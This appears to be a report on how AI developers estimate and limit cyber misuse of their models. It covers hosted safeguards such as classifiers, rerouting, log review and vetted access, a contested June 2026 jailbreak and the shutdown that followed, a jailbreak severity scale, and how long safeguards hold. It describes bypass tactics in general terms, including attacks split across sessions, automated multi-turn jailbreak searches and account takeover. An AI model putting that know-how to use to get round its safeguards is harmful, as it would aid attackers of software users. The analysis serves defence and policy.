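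*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack in more detail, estimating the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success and the damage from each successful attack. It assumes that attackers have complete access to the AI's dangerous abilities, either because they have got past a hosted model's safeguards or because they have modified open weights. This is the same as setting both middle factors in the simple formula to 100%, so the results are not estimates for a hosted model whose safeguards work.

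Murray and colleagues found no single factor that accounted for most of AI's effect. AI increased the number of attackers and attempts in some scenarios, and the success rate or damage in others. They advise against basing decisions on their exact figures, because the estimates are so uncertain.

Murray and colleagues treat an attack as a set of tactics that must all succeed, which also helps explain why the success rate can change quickly. If an attack had ten independent steps and each worked 80% of the time, the whole attack would work about 11% of the time. Raising each step to 90% would increase that to about 35%. A modest gain in reliability from fine-tuning or better tools could triple the number of successful attacks.

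The simple formula counts every successful attack equally, whether the victim loses a few files or a hospital has to close. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) argues that assessments should include the impact of attacks and the practical constraints on attackers as well as technical ability. To compare total harm, a developer would need to multiply the number of successful attacks of each kind by the damage each one causes.

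### Objections to the formula

One objection to the example is that it assumes 1,000 attempts in every case, whereas publishing a model changes who attacks and how often. Suppose publishing the capable model leads to 2,000 additional attempts by less skilled people. Half of these attempts use a version that will help, and 2% of that half succeed. That adds 20 successes, for a total of 120. The harm increases even though the average success rate falls from 10% to 4%.

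The assumption that only half get help is a guess, but a figure below 100% is reasonable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove an open-weight model's safeguards, although highly motivated attackers are a concern. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, likewise assumes that removable safeguards deter some opportunistic misuse but do not stop sophisticated attackers. An estimate of marginal risk also has to subtract the successes that would have happened without the release.

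Running a published model costs money, but the cost may be too low to make much difference. At advertised prices, AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run on its cyber range The Last Ones would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese open-weight models. The same run cost about $85 with the closed models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. These prices cover the use of a provider's computers, not what an attacker would spend to set up a private system that no provider could see.

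If costs deterred 40% of attackers from using the open model, the expected number of successes would fall from 100 to 60. Costs would have to deter 97.5% of them to match the hosted model's 2.5. Deterrence that high may be realistic for a very large model that runs only on expensive private hardware, but probably not for one that attackers can rent cheaply.

The factors also depend on each other, so multiplying them is correct only if each percentage describes the attempts that got through the previous stage. If a developer instead combines averages from separate tests, the result can be badly wrong.

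Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 attempts come from skilled attackers, who get help from the hosted model 32% of the time and would succeed with help 55% of the time. For the other 900 attempts, the figures are 2% and 5%. The overall averages are still 5% and 10%, and the host still cuts off half of the attempts that get help. But the hosted model now leads to about nine successes instead of 2.5, because the attackers who get past the refusals are mostly those who can make good use of the help. With open weights the total is still 100, so publication multiplies the number of successes by about 11 instead of 40.

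Attempts can also depend on each other. If one attacker finds a jailbreak and shares it, many others may get help at the same time. An average of 2.5 successes a year could mean two or three every year, or 50 in one year out of 20 and none in the rest. The second pattern is more dangerous if defenders can cope with a few break-ins but not with dozens at once.

The most important objection is that defenders can also use the model to find and fix flaws, which lowers the success rate. If publishing the capable model halved the rate from 10% to 5%, there would be 50 successes instead of 100. That is still 20 times as many as with the hosted model, but the formula leaves out attacks that do not use the model. Suppose there are 10,000 of these and 10% succeed. If better defences reduced that rate to 9%, they would prevent 100 successes, slightly more than the 97.5 that publication added in the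 original example. The release would then reduce the total number of successful attacks.

Whether this happens depends on how much more defenders gain from open weights than from hosted access, and on whether they fix flaws before attackers exploit them. In Commey's mathematical model, restrictions could hold defenders back more than some attackers. At the model's baseline rates, which are assumptions, about 61% of well-resourced attackers would find an adequate substitute within a year if the developer withheld the weights, compared with 50% of defenders. Publication would then give new access to a larger share of defenders than of those attackers. But it would also help nearly all the opportunistic attackers, who have few other options. Commey found that each of four policies, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted open weights, could be best under some assumptions.

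*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) lists the cost of adopting AI and the resources of attackers and defenders among the factors that determine which side benefits from wide access. A developer who expects defenders to benefit more should estimate that benefit separately. Otherwise readers cannot tell whether "low risk" means that few attackers will succeed with the model or that defenders will prevent enough other attacks to offset those that succeed.

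### A verdict with its conditions

A verdict based on inability can be fairly short. It should name the abilities that testers measured, the fine-tuning and tools they used, and the date by which they will test again. A verdict based on safeguards has to include more. With the invented numbers for the capable hosted model, an honest one might read:

> Over the next year, we expect low-skilled criminals to try to use this model to break into small companies about 1,000 times. We expect two or three of these attempts to succeed, including some that would have succeeded without the model. One such attempt in ten succeeds when the model helps freely, but we expect fewer successes because we run it only on our own servers, offer no fine-tuning, allow only 5% of attempts to get help, and cut off half of those in time. This estimate does not cover skilled or state-backed attackers, and it will no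 longer apply if a jailbreak spreads, we offer fine-tuning, or the weights leave our control. We will test it again within three months.

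## Safeguards that only a model's host can apply

Someone who asks a hosted model for help with an attack may face trained refusals, automated screening, a later review of the logs and an account ban. All of these except the refusals depend on the host's servers or on its ability to withhold service.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the predecessors of the 5.1 pair, on 9 June 2026. Like the 5.1 pair, they are a single model with and without cyber safeguards. The public got Fable 5, while Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders of critical software.

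### From request to ban

If a Fable 5 user asks for a working exploit for a browser flaw, the model may refuse because Anthropic trained it to. This safeguard doesn't require control over the servers running the model, but keeping the weights private stops users from training the refusals away.

Automated screening can block a request even when the model would otherwise answer it. Anthropic describes the design in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a later model that uses an adapted version of Fable 5's classifier. A small program called a probe checks the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. If the probe flags an exchange, a separate language model examines it, and the two results together determine whether the exchange is blocked. The screening covers everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user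 never typed can trigger a block.

OpenAI screens GPT-6 Astra in a similar way. In higher-risk uses, its system can pause an answer partway through while a separate check assesses whether the content is harmful. To do this, a host needs access to the model's internal computations and control of the connection that delivers the answer. People who run a downloaded copy have both, but little reason to install checks against themselves.

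Anthropic's apps pass flagged cyber requests from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, as they do with Fable 5.1, and tell the user about the switch. Opus 4.8 may also refuse the request. API customers have to set up the switch themselves, or the request stops, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. Rerouting requires a host that runs both models and controls which one answers.

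An attacker can also split the work into requests that each look harmless and spread them over several sessions or accounts, a tactic OpenAI includes in its threat model for Astra. A check on a single exchange will probably miss such an attack, but the host may be able to find the pattern in stored logs. For this reason, Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability, even when customers reach them through another company's platform. Anthropic says it will not train new models on the data. This safeguard works only if the traffic passes through servers whose logs the host can read.

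If the logs or classifiers point to an account, the host can act against it. OpenAI may add monitoring, make the model refuse more, restrict its cyber abilities, or suspend or ban the account. All these measures require control over who can use the model. A ban does little good if the same person can open a new account, which is one reason to check identities.

### One model, two products

With safeguards off, Mythos 5 built a full exploit in 221 of 250 attempts on known Firefox crashes. Fable 5 scored zero on the same test, and Mythos 5.1 later scored 245. The software company Box notes in *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release* that many headlines blurred the distinction between Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

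Anthropic made no attempt to evade the safeguards in the tests that produced this zero, and it set Fable 5 to block flagged requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8. The result shows that the classifiers recognise openly offensive work, but it doesn't measure how much help a determined attacker could get.

It also doesn't show what happens after rerouting. Opus 4.8 built 22 exploits in the same 250-attempt test with its safeguards off, so Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) overstates the model's limits when it says that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete these high-risk requests. But 22 is a tenth of the newer model's 221, so sending an attacker to Opus 4.8 removes most of the advantage, even if Opus 4.8 cooperates fully.

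Anthropic described Mythos 5 as having the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world, but concluded in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Fable 5 offers no such unique offensive capabilities. The conclusion about Fable 5 concerns what the public can get out of the model, not its underlying ability. Anthropic says Fable 5 performs effectively as well as Mythos 5 in sessions where no request is rerouted, which make up more than 95% of the total.

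### Inferring intent

Computer security is hard to police because attack and repair often require the same work. A programmer who wants to fix a flaw and a criminal who wants to exploit it both have to find it first, and they might send the model identical requests. Anthropic argues that the difference lies in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. The text of a request can't establish either, since anyone can claim to be a penetration tester, a specialist organisations hire to attack their own systems.

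Anthropic therefore sorts requests by how useful they are to attackers compared with defenders. When it brought Fable 5 back in July 2026 after a shutdown of more than two weeks, it described four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Building exploits, penetration testing, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to legitimate users |
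| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing malware | Allow, apart from mistaken blocks |

Even the prohibited category includes some techniques that defenders use regularly, such as evading detection software. Anthropic blocks them because attackers gain far more from them than defenders do. Searching for flaws can fall into either of two categories, depending on what other models can find, so the classifier incorporates a judgement about marginal risk. The boundary between these categories should move as competing models improve. It is also difficult to apply, because nobody knows how hard a flaw is to find until someone has looked.

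To avoid missing dangerous requests, Anthropic deliberately blocks some that are probably harmless, a buffer it calls the "safety margin". A request has to look clearly safe to get through, and a jailbreak that gets past the classifiers may unlock only requests within this margin, where the model's help is of little use to an attacker. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. After researchers at Amazon reported a way around the safeguards in June, Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks their technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

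Because attackers are rare, a wide margin blocks many harmless requests for each malicious one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 100,000 security requests come from attackers. A strict classifier that catches 99% of these and wrongly blocks 5% of the others stops 99 malicious and 4,995 harmless requests. A looser one that catches 90% and wrongly blocks 1% stops 90 malicious and 999 harmless requests. The strict classifier lets through one malicious request instead of ten, but it blocks about 4,000 more harmless ones. Only about 2% of its blocks involve an attacker, so one block would be a poor reason to ban someone.

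Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That average covers biology and other subjects as well as hacking, and includes many people who never ask about security. Anthropic says on its help page that users with routine cybersecurity tasks should expect high rates of rerouting. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were experiencing high refusal rates across the leading models.

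Anthropic soon relaxed its restrictions with Opus 5, released on 24 July, which lets everyone search source code for flaws. The model still blocks penetration testing, exploit building and searches for flaws in compiled binaries, which are finished programs without their readable code. Anthropic reasons that attackers more often have to work from binaries, while developers have the source. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic said it expected the new model's classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. In September, it extended the permission to search source code to Fable 5.1.

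Allowing flaw-finding was a large concession, because Anthropic's new public model, Opus 5, is very good at it. On OSS-Fuzz, an internal Anthropic evaluation based on open-source software, Opus 5 triggered at least a memory-safety crash in 79.4% of targets, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. It was further behind in exploitation, which Anthropic kept blocking. Opus 5 gained full control of 4 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5.

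Having the source code is only a rough sign of good intentions. Attackers can read open-source code too, and someone could find a flaw with Opus 5 and build the exploit by other means. Anthropic accepts that searching for flaws sometimes helps attackers, but cites a long-standing view among security experts that finding flaws and disclosing them responsibly helps defenders more. That argument is weaker when the person who finds a flaw keeps it secret.

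A host can also rely less on guessing users' intent by not letting them prompt the model at all. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that Claude Security, a tool for business customers, would run Mythos 5 in the background. The tool scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested patches. The customer cannot ask Mythos 5 for an exploit. This requires even more control than ordinary hosting, since the host limits both what goes into the model and what comes out. A list of flaws could still help an attacker, so the safeguard depends heavily on customers scanning only code they own.

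### Access for vetted defenders

A host can also check the person instead of the request. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has offered three levels of access since 6 October 2026:

- Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and confirming that a flaw is real. Individuals can apply with a government identity document, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- Red Team Access adds penetration testing and exploit development. It is open only to organisations, with up to 75 approved users each, and they must show evidence of their work and confirm that they run background checks.
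- Specialized Access is for authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, with up to 25 users per organisation. Anthropic reviews these applications together with the US government.

Extortion, mass destruction of data and denial-of-service attacks, which overload a service until it fails, are forbidden at every level.

Identity checks make misuse easier to trace but cannot show what an approved user will do. They also make approved accounts worth stealing. Anthropic requires Red Team organisations to use login methods that resist phishing, and OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual accounts in its Daybreak programme since September.

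OpenAI divides Daybreak into two levels. Blue gives approved defenders its general models with fewer restrictions, while Red gives them models trained specifically for security work. In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), OpenAI introduced one of these, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it built from GPT-5.6 Sol. It also published the share of advanced requests each model completed, including requests for exploit chains and ways to gain higher privileges. The figure for Astra comes from its system card.

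| Model | Access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Default | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Daybreak Blue | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

The rise from 1.5% to 95% reflects willingness more than skill, because the difference in skill between the two models is too small to explain it. OpenAI rates both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber High in cybersecurity, below Critical. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better on one test of exploit building, but Sol did better on ExploitBench under the benchmark's standard limit on turns.

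The figures also help show whether system-level screening or trained refusals block a request. Daybreak Blue removes the screening of cyber requests to Sol, yet Sol's completion rate for advanced requests rises only from 1.5% to 2.0%, so its trained refusals must stop nearly all the rest. For proof-of-concept exploits, the rate rises from 5% to 90%, so the screening had been blocking most of these requests.

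OpenAI therefore had to train a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to get past the refusals, whereas Anthropic could give defenders the same weights with different safeguards around them. The difference would matter if GPT-5.6-Cyber were stolen, because the thief would have a model that already refuses very little. According to OpenAI's page on *Daybreak Red*, the company does not support fine-tuning on the model, so approved customers, at least, cannot train away the remaining refusals.

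OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry additional risk, which the shared High rating does not reflect. If the risk from the specialised model is acceptable, it is because few people can use it and OpenAI has checked who they are.

The newer GPT-6 Cyber is more capable. In *Cybersecurity checks*, a guide for developers, OpenAI rates it Critical and tells customers to list the network addresses they will use before they send any requests. The guide gives no completion rate, so readers can't use it to compare the model's willingness with GPT-5.6-Cyber's.

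### Customers the host knows less about

Even on a hosted model, safeguards protect less well against businesses with a zero-data-retention agreement, under which the host does not keep their requests and answers. Screening still works because it happens while the model is running. Later review is weakened most, because the host has much less data for detecting an attack spread over many requests.

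OpenAI partly makes up for this by blocking individual suspicious requests from such customers, in addition to the account measures it uses for everyone. It can still limit their access if enough suspicious activity builds up. Anthropic does not require ordinary Opus 5 customers to let it keep their data, but it does require this of members of its verification programme. Organisations with an exemption for Fable or Mythos can still use the programme for internal work without data retention. Anthropic may therefore have the fewest logs for some of the customers it blocks least. This may be reasonable, since Anthropic has checked who they are, but it makes the initial vetting more important.

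When a company builds its own app on a model, one account may carry requests from thousands of people. OpenAI lets such companies attach an identifier to each user so that it can cut off one person after warnings and a human review. If a company doesn't do this, OpenAI may have to suspend the whole company, including users who did nothing wrong. Anthropic avoids some of this risk by not yet allowing verified customers to offer products in which other people can prompt the less restricted model.

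Some requests to OpenAI's API carry no lasting conversation identifier, which limits monitoring. OpenAI runs a separate monitor that looks for Astra acting against its user's wishes. This monitor can check such requests but cannot link them into a sequence or pause the conversation. A misuse monitor that needed the whole sequence would have the same problem.

When customers use a model through another company's cloud, the developer may also need that company's cooperation to see the traffic. On Google Cloud's Agent Platform, verified customers have to turn on data sharing with Anthropic. Anthropic also plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control, so later review could depend on access to the customer's storage.

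Only the host holds the weights in these arrangements, so it can still screen requests and end access. But a verdict that relies on monitoring should specify which customers the host can monitor fully and how long it keeps their data.

### Evidence that the layers work

Most of the evidence comes from the developers. Anthropic is the only source for the figure of zero for Fable 5, the 99% block rate for the Amazon technique and the expected 85% drop in interventions on Opus 5. OpenAI designed and ran the test that produced its completion rates.

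Outsiders have tested Fable 5's safeguards as well, though Anthropic reported the results. An unnamed partner found that the model complied with none of its harmful single-message cyber requests, even with 30 public jailbreak techniques. Real attackers can keep trying over many messages, so Anthropic also tested the model against an automated attacker that had 400 turns and could start again when blocked. Fable 5 resisted better than earlier public models, but most of the tasks were simple. Anthropic said at launch that, on more complex and realistic tasks, it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak of the system it runs for customers.

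Anthropic ran a bug bounty inviting outsiders to look for weaknesses in its safeguards. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, they found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works for a wide range of harmful requests. However, AISI made progress towards one in a brief initial test. That result deserves considerable weight because a serious attacker could spend much longer. Anthropic also reports that researchers at CAISI consider the safeguards extraordinarily strong, but it gives no measurements from their tests.

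OpenAI attacked Astra's safeguards with an automated search, one part of which used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on high-end chips. Jailbreaks that people had reported earlier no longer produced qualifying exploits on ExploitBench, but the search found new ones that got help with exploit development, and OpenAI added protections against them. Its testers had an advantage over real attackers because they could read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. Four private companies also tested the safeguards and could see at what stage the system had blocked them, but they found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria.

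These tests mostly show how the system responds to an attack as it happens. Log review and bans are much harder to evaluate, because the host can't count the attackers it misses. Neither Anthropic's launch announcement for Fable 5 nor its account of the relaunch estimates how many attackers these two measures stop, or how quickly. A host could estimate this by having testers pose as customers and spread an attack over several weeks and accounts, without telling the staff who review the logs.

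## When hosted safeguards fail

A host's safeguards can fail while the model stays on the host's servers. A user may find a jailbreak, a banned customer may buy someone else's account, or an intruder may log in as an approved defender. The host can respond to all of these because it still runs the model, but if someone steals the weights, it has no control over the stolen copy. A low-risk verdict on a hosted model depends on the assumption that none of this will happen or that the host will notice soon enough to limit the damage.

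### The June 2026 shutdown

In June 2026 a disputed jailbreak led the US government to limit the release of a leading AI model for the first time. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. By Thursday, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and reported it to Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not just Anthropic's.

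There are conflicting accounts of the next day. An official quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and provided no details of the threat. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused.

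The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It was an export control that required Anthropic to get government approval before any foreign national could use either model, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone by about 10 p.m.

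The government restored access in two stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Fable 5 stayed offline, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, which Lutnick confirmed on X, according to Fortune (2026). Fable 5 came back online on 1 July.

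Mythos 5 returned first, even though it has fewer safeguards. The case for it depends mainly on who can use it, which Lutnick could judge from a list of names. Anyone can use Fable 5, so the case for it depends on the safeguards that Amazon's researchers had just bypassed.

### How serious the jailbreak was

Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government was concerned about what else the safeguards were holding back. Sacks argued that a bypass is clearly serious if it lets people operate a cyberweapon. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because they were less capable than Mythos.

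Anthropic judged the jailbreak by what the researchers had obtained. It tried the same work on other models and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including the small and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the researchers had found.

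Anthropic has the better evidence on marginal risk, although it ran the comparison itself. If weaker models that people can already use produce the same exploit, Fable 5 gave attackers nothing new. But the comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers obtained, and the government was worried about what someone else might obtain with the same bypass. To find out, testers would have to use the bypass on tasks that only a Mythos-class model can do. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities, but it describes no such test in its account of the relaunch.

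Anthropic's description of the finding also changed. On 12 June the company mentioned only a few minor flaws that were already known. On 30 June it added the exploit code, a kind of output that Fable 5 was supposed to block, but still called the result routine defensive work.

The two sides also disagreed about how good a host's safeguards have to be. Anthropic objected that if governments recalled models over a single narrow jailbreak, developers would essentially have to stop releasing new ones. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, but Herrera and Nolan note that many experts know of no way to build them.

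*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the commitments Lutnick accepted in return for lifting the controls. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for its models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. The government thus accepted safeguards that might fail again, on the condition that Anthropic kept monitoring and repairing them.

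### Scoring a jailbreak

During the dispute, the two sides had no agreed measure of how severe a jailbreak is. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and four features determine the score.

| Feature | Less serious | More serious |
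|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how much useful help results | Existing tools or weaker models offer the same help | The help speeds up even experts |
| Breadth: how many kinds of request it opens | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization: how much skill and effort it takes | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
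| Discoverability: how easily attackers can obtain it | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | It is already public |

A jailbreak may require great skill at prompting language models but little knowledge of hacking, or the reverse. On the scale, Anthropic counts prompting skill under ease of weaponization and hacking skill under capability gain.

Anthropic adds the four scores to get a level. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below, so adding the scores works roughly like multiplying the underlying factors. But if the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is.

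Under that rule, Amazon's jailbreak would be CJS-0 if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything it unlocked. The score could be much higher if the government was right that the same method gave access to Mythos-level help. With the scale, both sides would have seen in June that they were arguing about capability gain, though it would not have settled the argument.

Because capability gain is relative to other tools, a jailbreak can become less severe without anyone fixing it. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw from December 2021. If a jailbreak had led a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else could, it would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

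This is a sensible way to measure what a jailbreak adds, but it lets a developer benefit from other companies' weak safeguards. If a rival's model offers the same help to anyone who asks, a jailbreak of Fable 5 counts for less. Over time, a developer could report nothing but CJS-0 findings while attacks became much easier for everyone to carry out.

The basic score does not include how quickly the host notices and closes a jailbreak. Reviewers can raise a level if there is no quick fix, or if the jailbreak has already revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software, but they can never lower it. That is reasonable for deciding which reports to handle first, since nobody knows at that point how long a repair will take. But a verdict about expected harm also has to account for how long the jailbreak keeps working.

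Anthropic has promised to start work on the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms them, and it is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock. It also opened a programme on HackerOne, a bug bounty platform, where researchers can submit suspected cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Reporting a jailbreak privately alerts the host and keeps the technique from spreading. Criminals who find one have good reason to keep it secret, so a lack of reports is weak evidence that the safeguards are working.

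Later verdicts refer to the severity of jailbreaks. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that it has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. If "critical" means the top level of Anthropic's own scale, jailbreaks rated High could still exist.

### How long safeguards hold

By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The forbidden answers these jailbreaks extracted were about as accurate as those from a similar model without safeguards.

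Finding a jailbreak has become harder for some models. AISI tested two models released six months apart. An expert took 10 minutes to jailbreak the earlier one, using a weakness that was already public. Jailbreaking the later one took more than seven hours and required a new technique. But both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. AISI often found safeguards on other subjects much easier to get past, so jailbreaks for hacking may take less time to find.

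More capable models do not reliably have better safeguards. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack, and AISI attributes most of the difference to how much work developers put into their defences. Automation may also reduce the effort attackers need. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

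Fable 5 held up better, though not completely. According to SC Media, AISI took a few hours to develop a jailbreak of the launch version that worked for single requests about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two days, AISI could get the model to carry out malicious multi-step tasks that used tools, but it never got the model to complete a long attack task. AISI warned that the testing period was short and its methods were still new, so these times don't show how Fable 5 compares with other models.

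*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for each of four models attacked under identical conditions. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. The estimate for Grok 4.5 was $58 across all the subjects tested and $24 for hacking. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one by its method would cost more than $14,000.

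These prices assume a low-effort attacker using FAR.AI's toolkit, which combines known methods. For some models, expert attackers found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The prices cover finding a jailbreak but not using it. One person might spend $14,000 to find a jailbreak and then share it with thousands of others for free, so how easily others can find it can matter more than the original cost.

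### What a host can undo

Even a universal jailbreak of a hosted model may be temporary. The host can retrain a classifier, ban the accounts that used the jailbreak, or withdraw the model. Anthropic shut down both models less than five hours after receiving the June order. Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 13 June, the day after Anthropic's shutdown. *China's GLM-5.2 Just Matched Mythos on Bug-Finding* (Sivesind, 2026) points out that Z.ai, by contrast, cannot see or control how people use its model once they have downloaded it.

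In the invented example of a capable hosted model, the number of successful attacks depends heavily on how quickly the host closes a jailbreak. A jailbreak that lasted all year raised the number from 2.5 to 40. If the host closed the same jailbreak after two weeks, the year's total would be about four, and if closing it took six months, the total would be about 21. Publishing the weights led to 100 successful attacks.

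A jailbreak that spreads widely could do more damage in the same two weeks. If ten times as many people as usual attempted attacks during that time, there would be about 18 successes in the year. The two weeks begin when the first attacker uses the jailbreak, which may be long before the host hears of it.

Repairing the safeguards doesn't undo help the model has already given. An attacker who has a working exploit can keep using it after a ban, and can sell it to people who never had an account. Only the defenders of the affected software can then end the danger, by fixing the flaw and getting users to install the update. Stored logs may help them if the host can use the logs to identify which flaws the attacker asked about and warn the software's makers.

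Withdrawing a model also takes it away from defenders. By late May, Anthropic's vetted partners had used an earlier version of Mythos to find more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, according to Sivesind. The June order stopped such work for two weeks, even at organisations that nobody had accused of misuse. A host may hesitate to withdraw a model that many defenders rely on, so assessors who count withdrawal as a safeguard in their verdict should state what would trigger it.

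### Whether to assume that safeguards will break

Given AISI's record, one could argue that a verdict should assume that every hosted model's safeguards are already broken. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and it thinks people will probably find universal jailbreaks eventually. The assumption also guards against developers' optimism about their own defences, and Murray and colleagues already make it when they model attackers.

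The weakness of this approach is that it ignores the value of delay. AISI argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models can delay when a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. It calls this period an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders can use the ability themselves and prepare for attackers to have it. The buffer cannot last long if open-weight models stay only four to seven months behind the best closed ones, but a few months may be enough to fix many flaws.

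Treating all safeguards as broken would also hide differences between hosts. By FAR.AI's estimates, finding a universal jailbreak costs more than 200 times as much for Fable 5 as for Grok 4.5. A verdict that ignored this would give developers little reason to improve their safeguards.

Whether a verdict should assume that safeguards will hold depends on the attacker and the harm. A government or a rich criminal group can afford $14,000 and several weeks of expert work, so a verdict that covers such attackers should assume that they will get past the safeguards. It should assume the same for any harm so severe that a single success would be unacceptable. For the much larger number of casual attackers, a developer can reasonably rely on the safeguards, provided it estimates how often and for how long they will fail, since nothing in AISI's results supports assuming that they never will.

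### Resold and stolen accounts

An attacker who can't get past a host's safeguards can look for an account with fewer. Buying an ordinary account mainly helps the attacker get around bans and identity checks, because the account has a clean record and the host's logs identify someone else as the user. The model still refuses, and the classifiers still screen every request. Taking over a vetted defender's account is much more dangerous, because someone with access to Mythos 5 may not need a jailbreak to build an exploit.

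Restricted access to Mythos failed in April, when outsiders got in using information from a data breach, according to Tom's Hardware. The same article cites a Semafor report, based on one person familiar with the matter, that the White House acted in June partly because it suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this suspicion in their talks about the jailbreak, and that Anthropic blocks access from inside China.

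Vetting mistakes can give the wrong organisations access without anyone stealing an account. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, report that the government approved a list of 111 organisations for Mythos and that Anthropic later added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm when the government asked. The firm widely named in the press denied any link to China. Whether or not the suspicion was correct, the host and the government had both vetted users and disagreed about whom to trust.

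Low jailbreak rates offer no protection against an intruder using a vetted user's account, because the host meant that account to have access. A verdict based on vetted access therefore depends on the host choosing the right people, those people protecting their accounts, and the host noticing if someone else starts using one. The host can close a stolen account, as it can block a jailbreak. But an intruder who had already collected enough of the model's answers could use them to train another model (distillation), passing on some of its skill without access to the weights.

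### Stolen weights

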